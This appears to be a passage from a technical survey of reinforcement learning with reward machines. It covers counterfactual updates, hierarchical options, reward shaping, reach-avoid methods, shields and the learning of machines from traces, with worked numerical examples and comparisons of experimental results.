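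Counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM) extends the baseline by updating the estimate for every non-terminal machine state after each step, not just the current one. For each state, the agent looks up the reward and next state that the machine would have given from there. This requires the machine's full transition and reward functions, whereas the baseline needs only the current machine state and the reward.

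Take the robot from the earlier example, with all estimates at zero, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. It has no coffee and steps down from (4,5) into the office at (4,4). The labelling function returns {office}, and CRM makes two updates:

| Machine state | Reward | Next machine state | New estimate for "down" at (4,5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$, the actual state | 0 | $u_0$ | 0 |
| $u_1$, the counterfactual state | 1 | *done* | 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5 |

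The robot has received no reward, but its estimate for stepping into the office in $u_1$, the "has coffee" state, is now positive. If it repeats the same unrewarded trip, the estimate for "down" at (4,6) in $u_1$ rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. When the robot later picks up its first coffee and returns to (4,6), "down" already has the highest estimate. Under the baseline, every estimate for $u_1$ would still be zero.

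The extra updates are valid because the machine state does not affect the environment. The step from (4,5) to (4,4) has the same probability whether or not the agent has coffee, so one observed step is a fair sample for every machine state. This is also why CRM with a table of Q-values converges to an optimal policy, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every product state.

In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026) study a case where this condition fails. In their simulated gene therapy, a patient's symptoms tend to worsen until the agent has visited certain gene sites in the right order, and tend to improve afterwards. Steps observed before this change are not representative of steps after it. They therefore restrict the counterfactual updates to automaton states in the same phase as the current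 one.

CRM is a simpler version of Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), the algorithm from the 2018 paper. QRM keeps a separate Q-function for each machine state and updates all of them after every step. When Q-values are stored in tables, the two algorithms are identical. With neural networks, QRM needs one network per machine state, whereas CRM trains a single network that takes the machine state as an input. CRM is also much easier to add to existing algorithms, because the extra experiences go into the replay buffer, the store of past steps the network learns from.

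Both versions can also share experience between tasks. In the 2018 paper's running example, an agent learns to deliver coffee, to patrol four locations, and to deliver coffee and mail together. The three machines have 13 states in total, and every step updates all 13 Q-functions, so an agent that passes the office while patrolling also learns something about deliveries.

### One sub-policy per transition

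Hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM) splits the task into "options", policies that each take control for a while and then hand it back. HRM creates one option for each pair of connected machine states, to move the machine from the first state to the second. A higher-level policy picks the next option based on the environment state and the machine state.

For "deliver coffee and mail to the office", this gives nine options. Five are for moving to a different machine state (coffee first, mail first, mail after coffee, coffee after mail, and the delivery), and four are for staying in the same one. The higher-level policy can learn to fetch the closer item first. In their experiments, Toro Icarte and colleagues left out the options for staying in the same state and those that led to failure.

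An option earns the machine's normal reward, plus a bonus if it triggers the intended transition and, where the designer sets one, a penalty if it triggers a different one. Every observed step updates every option, as in CRM. The higher-level policy learns only when an option ends. If the option ran for $k$ steps and collected a discounted reward $R$, the policy moves its estimate for choosing that option towards

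$$R + \gamma^k \max_{w} q(s',u',w)$$

where $w$ ranges over the options available next.

The bonus gives the agent something to learn from long before it completes the task, but it also trains each option to finish its own subtask quickly, even if the whole task takes longer. Suppose one coffee machine is 3 steps from the robot and 12 from the office, while another is 5 steps from the robot and 4 from the office. With a bonus of 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the "get coffee" option's discounted return is 0.81 for reaching the near machine and about 0.66 for the far one, so it learns to go to the near machine. The whole trip then takes 15 steps instead of 9, and the delivery reward, discounted to the start, is about 0.23 instead of 0.43.

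The higher-level policy cannot correct this because both coffee machines trigger the same transition, so it has only one "get coffee" option. CRM avoids the problem because its estimate for picking up coffee includes the value of what follows, which is higher at the far coffee machine. A designer could also give each coffee machine its own proposition and reward machine state, but this would make the reward machine larger.

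According to *Reward Machines*, HRM can converge to a suboptimal policy even in the tabular case. *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options* (2026) proves that a learner using options built from hierarchical reward machines finds the best policy among those that choose between the given options, a weaker guarantee than finding the best policy overall.

### Shaping rewards from the machine

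The third idea is to give the agent intermediate rewards and to calculate them automatically. It relies on potential-based reward shaping, which assigns a number Φ, the potential, to each state and replaces the reward $r$ with

$$r + \gamma\,\Phi(\text{next state}) - \Phi(\text{current state})$$

This change never alters which policies are optimal.

Camacho and colleagues compute the potential from the reward machine alone. They treat the machine as a tiny decision problem in which the agent can make any set of propositions true at will, and repeat the following update until the values stop changing:

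$$v(u) \leftarrow \max_{\sigma} \left[\, \delta_r(u,\sigma) + \gamma\, v(\delta_u(u,\sigma)) \,\right]$$

For the coffee machine at $\gamma = 0.9$, the terminal states have value 0. The best move from $u_1$ is to deliver, so $v(u_1) = 1$. The best move from $u_0$ is to pick up coffee, so $v(u_0) = 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. The potential is the negative of the value, so it is −0.9 in $u_0$, −1 in $u_1$ and 0 in *done* and *failed*.

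A harmless step in $u_0$ now earns 0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.9 = 0.09, and a harmless step in $u_1$ earns 0.1. Delivering the coffee earns 2, of which 1 is the original reward. But breaking a decoration earns 0.9 in $u_0$ and 1 in $u_1$, ten times as much as a harmless step in the same state.

The optimal policy survives this because the shaping rewards cancel out over a run. If $u_t$ is the machine state after $t$ steps, the discounted sum of the shaping rewards over $T$ steps is

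$$\gamma^T \Phi(u_T) - \Phi(u_0)$$

The first term is zero if the run ends in a terminal state and tends to zero if the run goes on forever, so the sum is 0.9 in both cases. A robot that breaks a decoration on its first step collects 0.9 at once. A robot that wanders forever without coffee collects 0.09 + 0.081 + 0.0729 + …, which adds up to 0.9. The four-step coffee route earns 0, then 0.1 twice, then 2, for a discounted total of 0 + 0.09 + 0.081 + 1.458 = 1.629. This is 0.9 more than the 0.729 that the route was worth before shaping.

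Failing therefore earns the agent a reward, but no more than it would get by doing no work at all. An agent that has just begun to learn lacks accurate estimates, however, so it may at first prefer the immediate 0.9. Toro Icarte and colleagues explain that they cannot give *failed* a worse potential than *done*, because the guarantee requires all terminal states to have the same potential. Time limits can also cause a problem. A run that stops after ten harmless steps in $u_0$ has collected only about 0.59, so if the learner treats the time limit as a real ending, breaking a decoration at once looks better.

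The minus sign causes the odd rewards for failure, and it is not essential. Parac and Ardon (2026), in *RM-VLM*, also run value iteration on the machine but use a positive potential. They apply a smaller discount factor to machine transitions than to ordinary steps, because one transition usually takes many steps. The table compares the two schemes on the coffee task, with 0.5 as an example of the smaller factor. (Parac and Ardon can also add a measure of progress within each stage, estimated from images, which the table leaves out.)

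| Event | Original reward | Shaping by Camacho and colleagues | Shaping by Parac and Ardon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless step without coffee | 0 | 0.09 | −0.025 |
| Picking up the coffee | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Breaking a decoration without coffee | 0 | 0.9 | −0.25 |
| Harmless step with coffee | 0 | 0.1 | −0.05 |
| Breaking a decoration with coffee | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Delivering the coffee | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |

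In the older scheme, picking up the coffee earns less immediate reward than standing still, and the only incentive to do it is that later steps earn 0.1 instead of 0.09. The newer scheme rewards the pick-up directly and penalises broken decorations. Both schemes leave the optimal policy unchanged.

### The experiments

The first tests, in 2018, compared QRM with Q-learning on the product and with two hierarchical methods that used hand-designed options. In the office, agents had to learn four tasks: deliver coffee, deliver mail, patrol A, B, C and D, and deliver both items, all without breaking a decoration. Over 30 runs, QRM quickly learned to do all four optimally. The hierarchical methods settled on suboptimal policies, and Q-learning had not found an optimal policy after 50,000 steps.

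The gap between QRM and the hierarchical methods looks larger in these results than it would on another scale, because the 2018 paper scored policies by discounted reward, which falls sharply with small delays. If the best policy takes 100 steps and another takes 104, the second scores 0.66 relative to the best at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 0.41 at $\gamma = 0.8$. It would score 0.96 on average reward per step, which the 2022 experiments use.

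These later experiments compared the product baseline, CRM and HRM, each with and without shaping. In the office environment, Toro Icarte and colleagues ran each method 60 times on the same four tasks. CRM soon solved all four optimally and far outperformed the baseline. HRM improved faster at first but levelled off below the optimum, as expected from the coffee-machine example. With only the coffee-and-mail task to learn, CRM was still the best, but its lead over the baseline was smaller.

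The second grid resembles the game Minecraft. Agents collect raw materials and turn them into objects across ten tasks. One task is to get iron and wood in either order and then use a factory to make a bridge. Each method had six runs on each of ten random maps. The ranking was the same, but CRM and HRM led by much more because rewards are rarer here. The paper describes plain Q-learning as hopeless in this domain.

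Water world is a box of coloured balls that bounce off the walls. The agent is also a ball, and its ten tasks involve touching other balls in a given order, for example red and then green. In two of the tasks, the agent fails if it touches any ball other than the next one in the sequence. Positions and speeds are continuous, so a neural network has to estimate the Q-values. Over ten maps with two runs each, CRM again found the best policies, while HRM again learned faster at first but ended with worse ones.

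HalfCheetah is a simulated running robot with six joints, and the agent chooses the force on each one. In the first task, the robot runs back and forth between two points and earns a reward of 1000 per lap, minus a small penalty for using force. Averaged over 20 runs, CRM completed about 9 laps in 1000 steps by the end of training, and HRM about 6. With HRM's options, the robot ran at full speed to the turning point and overshot it, whereas with CRM it learned to brake beforehand. The baseline algorithm was no better than random after 30 million steps, which took more than three days.

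The researchers designed a second task to favour HRM. The robot has to run past four markers to a fifth, F, and receives a reward of 1000 only there. HRM reached F in under 90 steps. CRM reached it in 120 steps in some runs but was unreliable. Counterfactual updates help when a step that earns nothing in the current machine state would have earned a reward in another. This happens often on the lap task, because a robot trying to reach one end often strays to the other. On the second task, a robot that has not reached F would have earned nothing in any machine state. HRM's options, by contrast, earn a bonus at every marker, and running to each marker as fast as possible is close to the best way to reach F.

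Shaping improved Q-learning and CRM on both grids, but it made HRM worse in the office. The researchers found a few other settings in which shaping helped HRM slightly, but they could not explain the general pattern. In the multitask water world, shaping made every method worse. Camacho and colleagues had found a similar split in 2019, when shaping sped up QRM on both grids but made no difference in water world. The theorem about optimal policies does not cover how fast a neural network learns or whether it finds an optimal policy at all.

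CRM and HRM need fewer steps in the environment, but they do more computation per step. In the tabular case, CRM makes one update at each step for every machine state of every task, and HRM makes one for every option. The table gives the average running times without shaping.

| Domain | Product baseline | CRM | HRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, one task | 2.5 seconds | 11.9 seconds | 16.1 seconds |
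| Office, four tasks | 2.9 seconds | 32.1 seconds | 38.6 seconds |
| Minecraft-like grid, one task | 0.9 minutes | 6.3 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Minecraft-like grid, ten tasks | 1.3 minutes | 49.2 minutes | 62.4 minutes |
| Water world, one task | 3.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.8 hours |
| Water world, ten tasks | 3.1 hours | 23.4 hours | 37.1 hours |
| HalfCheetah, laps | 7.7 hours | 6.4 hours | 5.2 hours |
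| HalfCheetah, reaching F | 7.1 hours | 7.4 hours | 5.7 hours |

The learning curves compare the methods after equal numbers of environment steps. This is the right comparison for a physical robot, because every step takes time and causes wear. In a simulator where steps take little computation, the baseline could take about eleven times as many steps as CRM in the same computing time on the four office tasks, and the curves do not show which method would then perform better. For the lap task, the 30-million-step run suggests that extra time would not have been enough for the baseline to catch up. All of these experiments also assume that the labelling function makes no mistakes.

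### What later work still uses

Of these techniques, counterfactual experience has seen the most use in later work. Olivieri and colleagues combine it with hindsight experience replay, which treats a failed attempt as a success at reaching whatever the agent did reach. They copy each run once per automaton state and then apply the hindsight method to the copies, so an automaton with four states yields eight artificial runs for every real one. *About Time* (2025) adds clocks to reward machines, for tasks with deadlines and waiting times, and generates experience for clock readings that did not occur. This raised returns significantly in two small test environments. In one test in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent using a machine with a counter learned its task only with counterfactual updates. In *RECREG* (2026), Goodall and Belardinelli say their method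 for keeping agents safe during training could adopt counterfactual experience and shaping.

Learning on the product of environment and machine states remains standard, although Parac and Ardon use a probability for each machine state instead of a single current state, because their event detector makes mistakes.

QRM now serves mainly as a baseline, and newer algorithms can beat it by a wide margin. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi, 2025) follows a suggestion in *Reward Machines* to apply that paper's ideas to agents that learn a model of their environment. Its algorithm, QR-Max, estimates the transition probabilities once and uses them for every machine state. It assumes that anything it has not tried often enough leads to the highest possible reward, which makes the agent explore systematically.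 A variant called QR-MaxRM is also given the reward machine and adds counterfactual updates.

Trapasso and colleagues measured how many steps each algorithm needed to match an optimal policy on three maps based on the office world, averaged over ten runs. QRM took 162,040, 225,140 and 9,910,340 steps, and QR-MaxRM took 4,150, 3,125 and 5,630. The third map is a 15-by-15 maze with two coffee machines, where a delivery from the better one is worth 1000 and one from the other is worth 1. QRM found the nearer, worse coffee machine first and kept returning to it for most of its training. This is consistent with QRM's convergence theorem, which guarantees an optimal policy eventually but doesn't limit how long that takes.

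## Reaching a goal while avoiding failure, 2018–2026

The reward machine for the coffee task discourages the agent from breaking decorations only by ending the run, so the agent loses the reward it could still have earned. Designers can also subtract a penalty for failure, change the value the agent learns so that it measures success directly, or block unsafe actions before the agent takes them.

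### Lost rewards and penalties

A discounted reward can favour a quick, risky route over a slow, safe one, as in the example of the slippery office floor. If success earns 1 on the last step and failure earns nothing, a 10-step route with a 10% chance of failure is worth $0.9\,\gamma^{9}$, and a 20-step route that never fails is worth $\gamma^{19}$.

| Discount factor | 10 steps, 10% risk | 20 steps, no risk | Agent's choice |
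|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.349 | 0.135 | risky route |
| 0.99 | 0.822 | 0.826 | safe route |

The agent prefers the safe route only if $\gamma^{10}$ is above 0.9, so γ must be above about 0.9895. If the detour were 100 steps longer instead of 10, γ would have to be above about 0.9989. The designer therefore has to know roughly how long the safe detours are before choosing γ.

A penalty tuned for one environment can be too weak in another, as Littman and colleagues' example showed, or too strong. If failure comes on the tenth step and incurs a penalty P, the risky route has value $\gamma^{9}(0.9 - 0.1P)$, and at γ = 0.9 the agent takes the safe route only if P is above about 5.5. In a second building, the only route has a 20% chance of failure, and the value of trying it is proportional to 0.8 − 0.2P, which is negative once P exceeds 4. The agent then stays where it is and never reaches the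 goal, although it could have done so 80% of the time. At this discount factor, no single penalty works in both buildings.

### A value that measures success

Hsu and colleagues replace the sum of rewards with two margins, usually distances. The target margin $l(s)$ is zero or negative inside the target set and positive outside it. The safety margin $g(s)$ is positive inside the forbidden set and zero or negative elsewhere. A run through states $s_0, s_1, \dots$ has the payoff

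$$\min_{\tau}\; \max\Big\{\, l(s_\tau),\; \max_{\kappa \le \tau} g(s_\kappa) \Big\}$$

and lower is better. The inner maximum is the worst safety margin up to step τ. The outer maximum compares it with the target margin at step τ, so the result is zero or negative only if the agent is in the target at that step and has not failed on the way. The minimum picks the most favourable τ. In the run below, the agent reaches the target at step 2 but clips an obstacle at step 1.

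| Step τ | $l$ | $g$ | Worst $g$ so far | Larger of $l$ and worst $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −2 | −2 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | −2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The payoff is 0.5, a failure. If the agent had cleared the obstacle with a margin of −0.5 at step 1, the payoff would have been −0.5, a success.

The value $V(s)$ is the best payoff that any choice of actions can achieve from $s$, and it satisfies

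$$V(s) = \max\Big\{ g(s),\; \min\big\{ l(s),\; \min_{u} V(s_u) \big\} \Big\}$$

where $s_u$ is the state that action $u$ leads to. The innermost minimum chooses the best action. The next one chooses between stopping here and going on. The maximum ensures that a violation at $s$ overrides anything good that comes later.

This equation can have false solutions. Take a robot locked in a room with $l = 2$ and $g = -1$, where every action leaves it in the same place. The equation reduces to V = max{−1, min{2, V}}, which every number from −1 to 2 solves, including negative ones that would mean success. The discounted version removes the ambiguity:

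$$V_\gamma(s) = (1-\gamma)\max\{l(s), g(s)\} + \gamma \max\Big\{ g(s),\; \min\big\{ l(s),\; \min_{u} V_\gamma(s_u) \big\} \Big\}$$

It treats the run as if it ended at each step with probability 1 − γ, and if the run ends, only the present margins count. For the locked robot, the unique solution is 2, the correct value. The update is also a contraction (it shrinks the difference between any two estimates by a fixed factor), so Q-learning with a table converges. The Q-learning rule printed in the paper takes a maximum over the next action where the equation needs a minimum.

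Discounting makes this value pessimistic, although it made the reward-maximising agent above reckless. Consider a corridor with no hazards, where $l$ is −1 in the target and 1 outside it, and $g$ is −1 everywhere. From $n$ steps away, $V_\gamma = 1 - 2\gamma^n$. This is at most 0, correctly indicating that success is possible, from up to 6 steps away at γ = 0.9, 68 steps at 0.99 and 6,931 steps at 0.9999. Hsu and colleagues prove that, in general, the set of states with $V_\gamma \le 0$ never includes a state from which success is impossible, grows with γ, and under mild conditions approaches the full set of states from which success is possible as γ approaches 1.

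The agent does not need to know the dynamics in advance, but the theory assumes that each action has a single outcome. The guarantee also applies only to the finished table of values, so the agent may fail many times while filling it in.

In the first experiment, a point moved steadily upwards and could steer only sideways to pass three obstacles and reach a target box. A conventional learner did well with a collision penalty of 1 and much worse with 0.1, and its paths often passed close to the obstacles. The reach-avoid learner had a higher final success rate and stayed farther from the obstacles. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the new value function, because the reach-avoid learner also received distances at every step and used γ = 0.9999, while the conventional learner received a signal only at the target or on failure and used γ = 0.95.

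In larger problems a neural network has to estimate the value, and the guarantee no longer holds. Hsu and colleagues measured how often the network predicted success where the learned policy failed, and how often it predicted failure where the policy succeeded.

| Problem | False-success rate | False-failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Car that can turn tightly | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| Car that turns widely | 7.9% | 2.5% |
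| Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft | 20% | 4% |
| Attacker evading a defender | 23.3% | 6.7% |

As a remedy, Hsu and colleagues simulate the network's policy rather than rely on the number the network outputs. Before each action, a supervisor runs the policy forward from the resulting state and allows the action only if the simulated run succeeds. Otherwise the reach-avoid policy takes over. With an exact simulator this eliminates false successes, but an opponent is hard to simulate. In the attack game, they tried tens of thousands of defender manoeuvres from sampled states where the simulated attacker had won. In 33% of those states, some manoeuvre stopped the attacker.

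### Certificates when outcomes are random

A 10% chance of failure has no place in a theory of single outcomes. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, handle randomness by training a second neural network alongside the policy. This network, V, is a certificate that the policy reaches the target without failing with probability at least p. They call it a reach-avoid supermartingale, after the term in probability theory for a random quantity that is never expected to rise. It has to meet four conditions:

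- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
- In every state outside the target where V is at most 1/(1 − p), the expected value of V after the next step is lower than its present value by at least some fixed ε > 0.

For p = 0.9, the third condition sets V to at least 10 in unsafe states. A gambler who starts with one coin and plays games with unfavourable odds has at most a one in ten chance of ever holding ten coins, because otherwise the expected holdings would exceed the starting coin. In the same way, V starts at 1 or less and has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10, so the system has at most a 10% chance of becoming unsafe before it reaches the target. Because of the fixed decrease ε, and because V cannot fall below zero, the run reaches either the target or the level 10 within 1/ε steps on average.

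A learner proposes a policy and a certificate, both neural networks, and a verifier checks them on a grid of points. To cover the space between the points, the verifier requires the certificate to decrease by a larger amount at each point. The extra amount depends on the grid spacing and on how fast the dynamics and the two networks can change. Points that fail the check become training examples for the learner, and the grid becomes finer. The loop repeats until the check passes or time runs out. The verifier needs the equations of motion, a bound on how fast they change and the distribution of the noise. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

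With three hours per run, the method certified success probabilities of 93.3% for a simple two-dimensional system, 92.1% for an inverted pendulum and 90.4% for a task with two obstacles. A simpler method that proves reachability first and then safety certified 83.4% and 47.9% on the first two tasks and nothing on the third. These figures are proven lower bounds, so the policies may succeed more often. In a second test, Žikelić and colleagues started from poorly trained policies. Certifying these policies without changing them failed on all three tasks. Adjusting the policy and certificate together gave 96.7% on the first system and 80.9% on the obstacle task, but failed on the pendulum. The guarantee applies only to the final policy, after the verifier has accepted it.

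*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives up this kind of proof so that its method can learn from experience. It defines a discounted value that is a lower bound on the probability of success. The routes at the start of this section show why discounting can produce such a bound, since their values at γ = 0.99 (0.822 and 0.826) are below their true success probabilities (0.9 and 1). The algorithm uses its bound as a constraint and minimises cost among the policies that meet it, so it doesn't need a penalty to trade cost against failure. The paper proves convergence to a locally optimal policy, which may not be the best one overall.

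### Blocking unsafe actions

None of these methods protects the agent while it is still learning. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) protect it with a shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. The shield is a small program between the agent and the environment that blocks actions that could lead to a violation. They build it from two automata. One accepts the traces that satisfy the safety condition. The other is an abstraction of the environment, which must allow everything the real environment can do but can omit details irrelevant to safety.

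The product of the two is a game. In each round the environment picks any observation the abstraction allows, and then the agent picks an action. The algorithm starts with all the safe states and repeatedly removes any state where some observation would leave the agent with no action that keeps it in the set. The remaining states are those from which the agent can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. The shield permits an action only if it leads to one of these states.

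In one example, an agent controls the inflow valve of a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. To limit wear, each new valve setting has to last at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and the highest level it allows is 99. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3 litres. The agent is otherwise free to act, and it learns to save energy without having to discover these limits by letting the tank overflow or run dry.

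A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace an unsafe action after the agent has chosen. In the second case, the agent may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

The guarantee holds from the first training step and for any learning algorithm, as long as the abstraction is correct. Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on two grids, a simulated car, the water tank and the Atari game Seaquest. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. Shields also sped up learning in most tests but did not change the score in Seaquest. Computing a shield took 2 seconds or less in the tests with reported times. The shields for the grids used exact models of the environment, and Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for such a model the method's main drawback.

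A shield enforces the safety condition but does not make the agent reach its goal. Because the game is built around the worst case, the shield also treats a 1% chance of failure like a certainty. In the building whose only route has a 20% risk, it would keep the robot from ever setting out. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that uses risk thresholds instead. The tool automatically translates a simulated grid world into a probabilistic model, computes the lowest achievable probability of ever entering lava, and builds the shield once, before training. For a second grid with a pursuer, it assumes that the pursuer plays as well as possible, so the agent does not have to learn evasion by trial and error.

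### Restraining bolts

*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) considers an agent whose sensors cannot detect the events in the specification. A restraining bolt, named after the devices that control droids in Star Wars, has its own sensors and an automaton compiled from a formula over finite traces. It passes the agent only the automaton's state and some extra reward. In one example, a robot serving at a party has the locations of the people and the drinks, but cannot detect who is a minor or who has already had a snack. The bolt can detect both, and its formula requires one drink and one snack per person and no alcohol for minors.

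In simulation, the robot learned to follow this rule after about a minute of computing. In the video game Breakout, one bolt made two different agents remove the bricks from left to right, although neither agent's state included the bricks.

De Giacomo and colleagues state that a bolt works only through rewards, so it does not guarantee compliance during training or strict compliance afterwards. They also present a theorem that the agent can learn an optimal policy from its own state and the machine state. But one step of the proof drops the bolt's hidden observations from the transition probabilities, which is valid only if those observations would not help to predict what comes next. At the simulated party, people sat in fixed, known places, so the robot could learn which seat to serve juice to. If the guests changed seats between parties, the robot would have to guess.

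### SPECTRL and its successors

Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2020), in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, designed a language for reach-avoid tasks with several stages. SPECTRL has four constructions:

- *achieve b*: b is true at some step.
- *φ ensuring b*: the run satisfies φ, and b is true throughout.
- *φ₁ ; φ₂*: the run satisfies φ₁ and then φ₂.
- *φ₁ or φ₂*: the run satisfies at least one of them.

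In SPECTRL, the coffee task is written as *(achieve coffee; achieve office) ensuring no decoration broken*. "Ensuring" covers the entire run, so breaking a decoration after the delivery still counts as a violation. SPECTRL cannot express tasks that repeat forever, such as a patrol.

A compiler turns the specification into a task monitor, an automaton with registers that store numbers. For each basic condition, the user supplies a score, such as the distance to an obstacle, that is positive when the condition holds. "And" takes the minimum of two scores, and "or" takes the maximum. "Achieve" takes the highest score over time, and "ensuring" takes the lowest. A completed run is successful exactly when its final score is positive. Several moments may count as reaching a waypoint, so the policy chooses when the monitor moves on, much like the "commit" action of an LDBA.

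An unfinished run gets partial credit for the stages it has completed and for how close it came to the next. This shaping never reverses the order of two runs, but unlike potential-based shaping, it preserves the best policy only when actions have deterministic outcomes. When outcomes are random, the problem from the start of this section returns. A policy that always succeeds with a score of 0.1 has an expected score of 0.1. A policy that succeeds with a score of 0.9 in 90% of runs and fails with a score of −0.2 in the rest has an expected score of 0.79, so the learner chooses the policy that fails more often.

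Jothimurugan and colleagues tested SPECTRL on seven tasks in which a simulated robot had to visit up to five points in order while avoiding an obstacle. The success rate came close to 100% in every run on five of the tasks, and in four runs out of five on the two longest. Two earlier methods did poorly on the three longest tasks, mainly because their policies had no memory of which points the robot had visited. SPECTRL has to be able to try actions in the environment but doesn't need a model of it, and it offers no guarantee about the learned policy's success rate.

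Its successor, DiRL, from *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (2021), turns the specification into a graph. Each vertex is a region of the state space, and each edge is a reach-avoid subtask in which the agent must get to the next region without breaking the constraints on the way. DiRL trains a separate policy for each edge and uses a shortest-path search to decide which edges to train and which route to take. *Logical Specifications-guided Dynamic Task Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) uses the same kind of graph and aims to learn the edge policies in as few environment steps as possible.

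The graph also makes it possible to prove a lower bound on the probability of completing a long task. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) combines SPECTRL with reach-avoid supermartingales. If the certificate for each edge covers every state in which the previous edge can end, their probabilities multiply. Three edges certified at 95% each give a probability of at least 85.7% for the whole task. As before, the guarantee requires known dynamics and applies only after training.

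### Traffic rules in a reward machine

Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, combine a reward machine with blocked actions. Their car drives in CARLA, a driving simulator, and chooses between speeding up, slowing down, holding its speed and changing lanes. The rules rest on a safe distance, the gap a car needs to avoid a collision if the one in front brakes as hard as it can. In the simplest case this is

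$$v\,\delta + \frac{v^2}{2a} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_f}$$

where $v$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the car and the one in front, $a$ and $a_f$ their maximum braking rates, and δ the reaction time. If both can brake at 6 m/s² and δ is 0.125 seconds, a car at 10 m/s needs a gap of 7.5 metres behind one at 5 m/s.

The reward machine has four states: keeping the lane safely, keeping it unsafely, changing lanes safely and changing lanes unsafely. The reward is the car's speed divided by its desired speed in the two safe states, and 0 in the unsafe ones. The next state depends only on the current traffic, so the machine stores no history and an ordinary reward function could give the same rewards.

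A separate table lists the permitted actions for each combination of safe and unsafe gaps to the four nearest vehicles. If the main network picks a forbidden action, networks trained on smaller sets of actions take over in turn until one picks a permitted action. Unlike the shields of Alshiekh and colleagues, the table is not computed by solving a game, so there is no proof that a safe action will always be available.

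The results below compare this method with a baseline in which a rule-based driver takes over in dangerous moments. In the adversarial settings, neighbouring vehicles sometimes force their way into the car's lane.

| Setting | Full method: no collision | Full method: manoeuvre completed | Takeover: no collision | Takeover: manoeuvre completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes | 100% | – | 89.1% | – |
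| Merging | 100% | 89.8% | 48.2% | 89.3% |
| Exiting | 100% | 80.2% | 97.8% | 0.1% |
| Two lanes, adversarial | 92.9% | – | 78.1% | – |
| Merging, adversarial | 95.4% | 94.2% | 85.3% | 93.8% |
| Exiting, adversarial | 92.7% | 81.5% | 75.1% | 10.1% |

In exiting, the takeover method avoided collisions in 97.8% of runs but almost never took the exit, so safety alone is a poor measure. The completion figures must also include some runs with collisions, since the same method completed 89.3% of merges but only 48.2% of its merging runs were free of collisions. The probability of completing the task without a collision is therefore known only within a range, which is 74.2% to 81.5% for the full method in adversarial exiting.

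Yan and colleagues conclude that their method avoids collisions in training and deployment. It had no collisions during training in any of the six settings, but the deployed policies collided in 5% to 7% of adversarial runs, and in 13.4% of runs on an adversarial road with more than two lanes. In ordinary two-lane traffic, two simpler baselines that check each action against the safe-distance rule also had no collisions.

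The reward machine contributed less to safety than the other parts did. In the adversarial two-lane setting, removing it lowered the share of collision-free runs from 92.9% to 87.1%, while removing the extra networks that replace forbidden actions lowered the share to 38.8%. The tests were easier than real highway driving because the car's top speed was 10 m/s (36 km/h) and the simulator supplied the exact position of every vehicle.

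## Learning the machine from experience, 2019–2026

In the work described so far, a person wrote the reward machine, automaton or formula. From 2019 on, researchers also had agents infer the machine from the events and rewards they observe. Someone still has to supply the labelling function, and the methods below assume that it makes no mistakes. (Parac and colleagues extended one of them to unreliable event detectors.)

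### Two traces and sixteen machines

Suppose a robot has made two runs. In the first, it went straight to the office and received a reward of 0. In the second, it picked up coffee, which earned 0, and then went to the office, which earned 1. Without the empty steps, the traces are "office" and "coffee, office".

A machine with one state gives the same reward every time it reads *office*, so it cannot explain the data, where *office* earns 0 in one run and 1 in the other. A machine with two states can, but *coffee* must lead from $u_0$ to $u_1$, and *office* must earn 0 in $u_0$ and 1 in $u_1$.

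The two runs leave everything else open, including where *office* leads and what a second coffee does. If rewards can only be 0 or 1, there are 256 two-state machines over these two events, and 16 of them fit. In one of the 16, *office* leads from $u_0$ to $u_1$, so the robot earns 1 by visiting the office twice without any coffee. In another, picking up a second coffee cancels the first. Three more runs are enough to single out one machine:

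| Additional trace | Rewards | What it establishes | Machines left |
|---|---|---|---|
| office, office | 0, 0 | Visiting the office without coffee changes nothing | 8 |
| coffee, coffee, office | 0, 0, 1 | A second coffee earns nothing and changes nothing | 2 |
| coffee, office, office | 0, 1, 0 | Each delivery uses up the coffee | 1 |

Larger machines also fit the traces. A machine with a separate state for every prefix of every trace always fits, but it doesn't generalize to new traces. Learners therefore usually choose the machine with the fewest states that fits. The search space grows quickly with the number of states. With the coffee task's eight possible labels, there are about $2 \times 10^{19}$ transition functions for four states and about $6 \times 10^{57}$ for eight.

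### Predicting what comes next

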